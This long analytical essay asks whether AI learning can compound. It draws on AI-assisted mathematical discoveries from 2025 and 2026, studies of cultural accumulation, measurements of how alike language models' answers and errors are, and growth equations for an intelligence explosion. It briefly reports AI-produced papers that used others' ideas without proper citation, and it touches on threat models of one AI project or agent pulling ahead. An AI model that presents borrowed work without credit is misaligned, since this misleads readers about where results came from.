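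Finding a lost proof is useful, but people easily confuse it with proving something new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers and proved nothing new. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, even if one has been published.

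### Points at equal distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 4 others at distance 1 and 12 at distance 5, since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid until the distance 5 becomes 1 gives each of these points 12 partners. Doing the same with the distance √1,105 gives 32. Erdős showed that larger grids allow more and more partners per point, but that this number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. He conjectured that no other arrangement does essentially better.

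In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then published a simplified proof with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. A grid point (a, b) represents the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b can be any fractions, these numbers form a "number field" of degree 2, and other fields have higher degrees. Erdős in effect stayed in one field and used larger and larger numbers from it, while the model kept the numbers within a fixed size and moved through an endless sequence of fields of higher and higher degree.

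A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the partners per point by 2. After ten steps there are 10³⁰ points with about 1,000 partners each. In general, n points have about n^0.1 partners each, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. Erdős's conjecture rules out partners per point growing as a fixed power of n.

The actual power is much smaller, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the version Alon and colleagues work out explicitly. The Decoder reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, puts the gain at roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, doubling the partners per point takes about 70 doublings, or 10²¹ times as many points. The result settles the conjecture but not the original question, because the best proven upper limit is still far higher.

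The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, given only the statement of the problem. People then used another AI tool to improve the writing. OpenAI asked the number theorist Daniel Litt to check the argument, and he was soon convinced. Sawin simplified part of the argument.

### Why nobody had made the connection

The proof applies a known tool in a new place. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build the infinite sequences of fields it needs, and Hendrik Lenstra used such sequences to construct error-correcting codes in 1986. Erdős's own grid already relied on number theory. Bloom calls the new construction a natural but difficult generalization of the grid and says it brings no powerful new geometric tools.

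Sawin explains that the step was still hard to see because the obvious method, used with any single field, gives the same result that Erdős got from his grid, so nothing suggests that changing the field could help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found that approach "very scary" because it takes a lot of time and often fails.

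Bloom thinks a person would have needed to meet four conditions at once:

- spending serious time on the problem
- trying to disprove something that Erdős firmly believed
- expecting other number fields to be worth the effort
- knowing the relevant number theory well

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He suspects that this list is much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a closely related conjecture using tools that were new and surprising in the subject. Gowers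 had first misheard the news of the disproof as news of a proof, and was relieved to learn of his mistake. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to one of the best journals in mathematics without hesitation.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. But nobody had a reason to do so, and the model made the necessary connection without a hint. Her account of the mathematicians closely resembles Gick and Holyoak's experiments, in which students had everything they needed and failed mostly because they didn't notice the connection.

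The result therefore counts against the argument's fourth premise, at least in mathematics. One system connected two fields after specialists had failed to do so for eighty years, but its work depended on tools that many people had built. Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Mathematicians then used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, according to Quanta Magazine.

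### A counterexample that fits in one post

The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that move points using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. For example, one such function moves (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by moving (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function enlarges or shrinks a tiny region around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial function will always undo the original one. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* mentions several claimed proofs, two by famous mathematicians, that all contained subtle errors.

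In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It moves (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the function doubles the volume of every tiny region and turns it into its mirror image. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that the function sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). The function therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. Anyone can check the three points by hand. For the second, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

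Proof-checking programs confirmed the result almost immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle to verify it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published checks in Lean the same day. The conjecture is still open for functions of two variables.

The model's contribution is harder to determine. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem, and Alpöge ran the model. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found the example. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows how someone could have found a counterexample with very simple mathematics. Four days after the announcement, a mathematician named Speyer gave a geometric explanation involving the lines that touch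 a curve. Gao (2026) extended this idea in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, with help from Claude on the proofs.

The counterexample is new, but there is little sign that it connected separate fields, since both the problem and the formula belong to algebraic geometry. The closest thing to a new concept is the geometric explanation, which came afterwards.

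Experts disagree about how impressive the disproof is. Abhishek Saha told New Scientist that this was probably the biggest conjecture AI had played a significant role in settling, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, says that it "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. But blind checking could not have found this example. Three polynomials of its size have 239 coefficients in total, and even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ combinations. Some idea must have narrowed the search, whether it came from Alpöge or the model.

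A sequel shows how people and AI systems can divide this kind of work, with people proving a connection between two conjectures and the models finding counterexamples. Mathematicians had proved in 2017 that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so refuting the Jacobian conjecture also refuted the Gaussian Moments Conjecture. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that its author told ChatGPT the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might have a small counterexample. ChatGPT produced one with four variables, and Claude then found one with three.

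### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Famous successes don't show how often AI systems fail. In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom published a more systematic test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models tried to prove or disprove every one, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. They had no internet access, but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A solution counted only if Lean accepted the proof.

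GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Main method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets in which all subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | Linear algebra |
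| Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | Elementary step-by-step colouring |
| Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | Elementary, in three versions |
| Networks with enough links to contain every small tree | Proved | 1 of 3 | Counting orderings |
| How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | Not yet well understood |

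The problem in the first row dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of numbers in which any two different selections have different totals. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes with large enough sets.

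Most of these solutions don't seem to support the third premise. Linear algebra, counting and step-by-step arguments are everyday tools in this part of mathematics, so Astra seems to have made important advances without connecting distant fields. Bloom calls the proof about trees "surprisingly short and elegant", which suggests that people had overlooked an argument close at hand. The last proof is the most difficult of the five, and he expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take some time. Nobody can say yet whether it contains a new concept.

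The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them. But the test may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean.

These figures also went out of date quickly. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone using any method, and many of them came from a single OpenAI release.

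### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them. That rate isn't comparable with Epoch AI's 3%, because the problems were different and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

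Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first withdrawals, and Infobae adds that OpenAI later corrected other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain mistakes, possibly serious ones.

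If each family has one main result, about 216 of these results have no Lean proof, and an expert who spent a week on each would need more than four years to check them all. The most striking claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when the collection appeared, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

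A proof that Lean accepts may contain no new idea, because Lean checks whether the conclusion follows, not where the argument came from. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, presented results by Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. It will take people who know each field's literature well to sort hundreds of manuscripts into forgotten results, known tools used in new places, and new concepts.

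None of the 2026 results that mathematicians have examined closely clearly introduces a new concept, though that may change. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions, and he doesn't expect progress in AI mathematics to level off soon.

### When the check is an experiment

AI systems can tolerate frequent failure in mathematics because a failed attempt uses only computing time. Astra needed 34 attempts per success in Epoch AI's test, and the proof checker Lean ensured that no failure passed as a proof. If each attempt had required a three-month laboratory experiment, one success would have taken eight and a half years of laboratory time. The checker also lets a system practise on its own attempts, much as self-play does in Go.

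In February 2025 Google described an AI "co-scientist" that had taken two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It proposed that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already reached the same answer through years of experiments, but had not published it. The system had read an earlier paper by the same group that contained part of the answer. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published separately and the system had put them together. As with Erdős's points, the AI had connected known results, but this time only laboratory work could show that the connection was right.

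Mathematics also suits these systems because so much of it is written down. A published proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, whereas laboratories and factories depend on skills that nobody has recorded. A system that has read the whole literature therefore has a more complete picture of mathematics than of biology or engineering, and is more likely to find a useful connection in mathematics by reading alone.

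## Human groups and copies of one model: who does the learning

The fourth premise, that connecting domains takes many different learners, is supported mostly by evidence from human societies, which know far more than any of their members. The BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people of the Congo Basin, use 32 medicinal plants. Gorillas use nine of these and chimpanzees six. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, no single BaYaka person knew all 32. If knowledge builds up only in groups, a lone machine might not get far, however clever. But thousands of copies of one AI model can also work as a group, and they can exchange what they learn in ways that people can't.

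### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet expected superhuman AI to come from billions of people working over a very long time, because no individual could build it. He concluded that a single AI could not build a better AI alone either.

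In a reply published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this conclusion depends on a general rule that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilization has. The rule fails for Go, where AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of collective work in three days. Anyone who thinks the rule still holds for building AI has to explain why. One possible reason is that a new AI design is much harder to test than a Go move.

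Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He thinks groups waste much of their combined brainpower because speech carries so little information. But Kasparov had learned from other people's chess, which weakens the match as evidence against Chollet.

Chollet also doubted that better brains would make much difference, because people with very high IQs don't have correspondingly great power over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all have nearly the same design, and that nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that people would walk on the Moon.

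Culture may explain much of the gap between people and chimpanzees. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. Because the children were so young, the result doesn't rule out that adults would do better on the physical problems. But it does suggest that a fairly specific change in individual brains allowed culture to accumulate, and that culture then produced most of the gap. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

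Chollet's other evidence was that science advances at a steady pace even though the effort behind it keeps growing. In his view, physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He expected bottlenecks to hold back any self-improving system in the same way. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science but blamed human institutions. He added that every new person starts learning from scratch, which a copied program would not. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. But the number of people and researchers grew too, so economic growth doesn't show that a fixed set of learners can compound its knowledge.

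### What Tasmania may have lost

The best-known evidence that knowledge depends on the size of a group comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They had few kinds of tools, made no bone tools and didn't eat scaled fish, although archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older sites. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the population had been too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

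In his model, everyone copies the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, and a few turn out better. A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement. With N people, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill therefore declines if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). A group needs about 600 people to maintain a skill if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

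Critics dispute both the history and the explanation. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life. Other researchers have suggested that giving up fish made sense if seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort. Some of the supposed losses are also uncertain. Archaeologists rely partly on bone points that could have pierced skins to infer that people once wore fitted winter clothing, but the clothes have not survived.

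Comparisons between societies haven't settled whether larger populations have more complex technology. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania did. Mark Collard and colleagues found that population size did not explain differences in technology among hunter-gatherers in western North America. Henrich's defenders reply that contact with other groups matters too, not only the number of people in one place.

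Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his mechanism hardly applies to software. A computer can copy a model without error, so α is practically zero and one copy is enough to preserve a skill. Further training can make a model forget things, but its developer can keep the earlier version.

### Why full sharing reduced variety

Better contact doesn't always help a group innovate. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students play a computer game in groups of six. Each player tried to make a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

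Each player had 72 attempts. In twelve of the groups, each player saw the results of all five others after every attempt. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns making short visits to other pairs.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
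| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven partly connected groups that found both ingredients combined them and reached the next level, but none of the fully connected groups reached it. The fully connected groups were ahead early but got stuck because players copied success too quickly. In almost 70% of cases, a player adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. Once everyone was using A1, trying B1 meant accepting a lower score, so hardly anyone explored the other path. Fully connected groups found their best remedy after 35 attempts on average and made no progress in the second half of the game.

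Separating the pairs didn't guarantee that they would take different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path. If each pair had chosen by coin toss, this would happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve. In the other two, pairs on different paths met too early, and the less successful pairs switched.

The result also depends on the task, which Derex and Boyd designed to reward joining two separate lines of work. They note that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in a game where players searched a map and could jump to any point on it. Learning from others was also easy in the remedy game, whereas in real life a small isolated group may lose skills, as Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. Derex and Boyd therefore expect moderate contact to work best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd reached the same conclusion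 with a simulation in *Divide and conquer* (2018). In another model, from *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, better-connected groups became more proficient at fewer things.

### Copies that share everything

Copies of one model can be better connected than any human group. During training, developers commonly run many copies at once on different examples. Each copy calculates how its settings should change, and the system averages these changes and applies them to every copy. If 1,000 copies each worked for a day and training captured everything they learned, every copy would have 1,000 days of experience. A person would need about 167 hours to hear a ten-minute report from each of 1,000 colleagues.

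In practice, sharing is less complete. A model usually doesn't change while people are using it, so its developer has to collect records of the work and train on them later. But even imperfect sharing removes much of the burden of knowledge, because a new copy doesn't need twenty years of education.

Sharing everything this way also makes the copies identical again, so a developer could recreate the problem of the fully connected groups on a much larger scale. To avoid this, the developer can train several versions separately and combine their discoveries later, which is far easier than reorganizing a society.

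There may be even better ways to share. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated ten agents combining elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. A language model wrote and improved the rules for who told whom about which combinations. The best rules took account of what each agent already knew, and groups using them discovered up to 37% more elements than groups with standard patterns of sharing. The advantage disappeared when they kept the same senders, recipients and timing but chose the information at random. They limited each agent to 20 messages per step to imitate the limits of human attention, so a machine that could take in everything might gain less from careful sharing.

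### How alike the models' answers are

Identical copies of a language model can give different answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers asked models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using a similarity score that is close to 1 when two answers mean the same thing. For 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced word-for-word the same motto for a social media page.

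Jiang and colleagues' most famous example was a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons, such as a glacier or a candle. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

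Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that two answers to one question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Changing the prompt also made answers more varied. The original study had not compared the models with people, so it couldn't show that the models were unusually alike.

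Davey, Adelöw and colleagues make that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026). They gave 23 openly available models 390 prompts in 13 languages, all of which volunteers had already answered.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| From one model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, which many of the models handle badly. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were four times as long as the human ones. Cutting all the answers to 500 characters barely changed the result for a single model, but Davey and colleagues didn't report that check for different models, so the figure for different models is less certain.

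Similar metaphors do little harm, but shared mistakes make it harder for a group to correct itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, which suggests that variety may shrink as models improve.

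A standard formula in statistics estimates how much a group loses when its members' errors are correlated. If N members have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent members. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, thirty forecasters are worth about 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2 they are worth 4.4. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

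### Varied teams against uniform ones

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied this formula to teams of up to thirty models. The models answered a question, then twice read each other's answers and revised their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the final answers from thirty copies of one model had about as much variety as 1.2 independent answers. The copies had mostly agreed before the discussion began.

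On arithmetic problems, where the copies started with more varied answers, discussion reduced the variety. Thirty copies that reconsidered their answers alone kept about six effective answers, but thirty that read each other's kept only 1.8. Much the same happened in Derex and Boyd's groups. Individual copies corrected some of their mistakes during the discussion, but the team's final vote was no more accurate than without it. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit. Most of their models were small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

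Variety helps only if the group can recognize a good answer. Suppose the best model scores 70 on average. A mixed team's answers average 60, which is what the team would score by choosing at random, but the best answer in each batch averages 80. To beat the best model, the team needs a judge that captures more than half of that 20-point gap.

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) tested this idea on 42 tasks, comparing each team with a single copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. A score of 0.5 means the team and the single copy did equally well.

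| Team | How it produced one answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed models | A judge chose the best | 0.810 |
| Copies of Opus | A judge chose the best | 0.512 |
| Mixed models | Majority vote | 0.496 |
| Mixed models | A model blended all the answers | 0.179 |

The mixed team did well only when a judge chose among its answers. Independent judges couldn't tell the Opus copies' answers apart in any of 756 comparisons, so there was nothing to gain by choosing between them. The effects stayed in the same direction but shrank by more than half when judges who hadn't helped choose the answers did the scoring. Blending answers scored low, which may explain why an earlier study of blended answers found that copies of one strong model beat a mixed team.

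These results support the fourth premise, but much depends on the domain. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify with nearly perfect accuracy whether an argument is valid, so a varied team should have a large advantage. Where nobody can recognize the best answer, adding different models may make the result worse.

These experiments all lasted a few rounds, whereas human culture builds up over generations. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where language-model agents could leave behind texts and other artefacts for later agents to use. Some populations built on earlier work and set up institutions, while others collapsed. The outcome depended on the pressures the agents faced and the limits on what each could do, not on intelligence or numbers alone.

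### Many small pieces or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely because, in his view, most capability comes from a huge number of small pieces of knowledge and technique. He argued that no project could discover more than a small share of them, so all projects would copy and trade, and the whole economy would advance together. He pointed out that farming and industry had greatly accelerated growth without leaving any one farm or factory in control of the world.

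Yudkowsky thought a few general insights could matter far more. He argued that evolution had turned an ape's brain into a human one with relatively few design changes, and that people had then learned the content for themselves. The first project to find comparable insights could build an AI that also learned the content for itself.

Suppose a system's ability depends on 1,000 equally valuable pieces. A project that finds 20 of them before anyone else has a lead of 2%. If the same ability depends on five equally valuable insights, finding one first gives a lead of 20%.

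Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, since one fairly simple method had replaced a large body of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that a single game is weak evidence of how large most innovations are. The steam engine fits Hanson's view better, since many other improvements together raised its efficiency far more than Watt's condenser did.

Language models depend on an enormous amount of content that millions of people wrote, as Hanson would expect, but a single network can learn it all with one general method, as Yudkowsky would expect. The similarity between different companies' models is evidence against one project gaining a lasting lead, because it suggests that the models have learned much the same things from much the same material.

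### Knowledge that firms keep

Some useful knowledge is not available to train on. Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, compares the idea of one all-knowing AI with central economic planning. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among people who each understood their own circumstances. Lee thinks that much of the important knowledge about rockets and computer chips is likewise held by the companies that make them, so he expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from rocket companies or their partners. This would lead to many competing systems, none of them able to take over.

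Some of this knowledge is secret, and some is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to explain it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found nobody who had succeeded from written instructions alone. Everyone with a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

An AI could pick up tacit knowledge as an apprentice does, by taking part in the work. If copies of one model worked in thousands of firms and pooled their experience, the model could learn more trades than any person. But the firms would have good reason to forbid the pooling, since it could pass their methods to competitors. Lee's objection is therefore strongest as a claim about ownership, because it explains why one system might not be allowed to learn everything but doesn't show that it would be unable to.

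### What counts as one agent

The argument's conclusion is that no single agent's learning can compound without limit. Whether this applies to 10,000 copies of one model that pool their experience depends partly on whether they count as a single agent.

| What makes something one agent | How many agents the copies are | What remains of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One running copy | 10,000 | The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't limit the group |
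| One store of knowledge | 1 | The copies may lack variety |
| One set of goals | 1, even if some copies are replaced by different models | Variety no longer sets a limit |

The conclusion is easiest to defend if each running copy counts as a separate agent, since a single copy has limited time and can hold only so much material in view. But this version of the conclusion has almost no bearing on superintelligence, because a developer that wanted more learning would run more copies.

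If one store of knowledge makes one agent, the pooled copies are a single learner with an enormous amount of experience. There is then some evidence for the fourth premise, since copies of one model repeat each other's ideas and mistakes. But this evidence shows that adding more copies of today's models helps little, and it doesn't show that their learning must stop. In May 2026 one model connected number theory with Erdős's problem about distances, so a lack of variety evidently doesn't prevent every connection between fields.

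Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet uses the third definition, under which shared goals are enough to make a group one agent. A company could then train several quite different models with the same goals, let them explore separately, and bring them together under a good judge. They would be one agent with the variety that the fourth premise demands. Slow experiments or firms withholding what they knew could still hold back its learning, but a human society would face the same obstacles.

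## AI research done by AI: whether improvement compounds

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, which is the kind of feedback that Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. But such feedback doesn't always lead to rapid improvement. Steam engines helped produce the coal and iron for more steam engines, yet their efficiency rose slowly. AI research will keep accelerating only if each improvement speeds up the work by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Economists have expressed this condition as an equation, and several recent papers try to estimate it from data.

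### The standard equation

In the usual model, A stands for an AI system's capability, and it grows at the rate

k·A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord derives this form from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, recent papers often let A measure efficiency instead. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. λ measures how much this extra labour speeds up progress. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

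Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3. When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 2^−0.3, or 0.81. Growth is then 23% faster, and r is 1.3. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.6, then r is 0.7 and growth slows by 19% with each doubling.

The table shows what happens if k is 1 per year and A starts at 1.

| Years | A if r = 0.7 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.3 |
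| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 20 | about 2,200 |
| 10 | about 100 | about 22,000 | infinite after 3.3 years |

With r = 1.3, A equals (1 − 0.3t)^(−1/0.3) after t years, so it becomes infinite after about 3.3 years, when 0.3t reaches 1. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.7, A equals (1 + 0.3t)^(1/0.3), and its growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 25% after ten years. Returns diminish whenever r is below 1, but A still grows without limit.

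Some papers define r as λ/β, which gives 2 in the first example and 0.5 in the second. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, because both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. But putting the ratio into the equation above will give the wrong dates.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. A limit that the equation leaves out, such as the best possible algorithm or the available training data, would eventually make A level off. The equation could still be a good guide until then. In the table, a system that stopped at 2,200 after three years would be about a hundred times ahead of one growing exponentially.

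### How long each cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in cycles. They design a model, train it, test it and put it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't become infinite. A singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, requires generation times to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into that time.

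Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point speed becomes infinite. If making a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, speed still rises 16-fold in the first three years and nine months, but after that it doubles every three months. This is ordinary exponential growth, at a rate of 16-fold per year.

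Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continues, it will eventually overtake every exponential but remain finite at every date. Ord thinks this is much more likely than a singularity if AI research becomes explosive. He describes a plausible path in which growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, becomes exponential again at a faster machine speed, and finally plateaus.

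Ord estimates that generation times range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for changes to the software that a model runs inside. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

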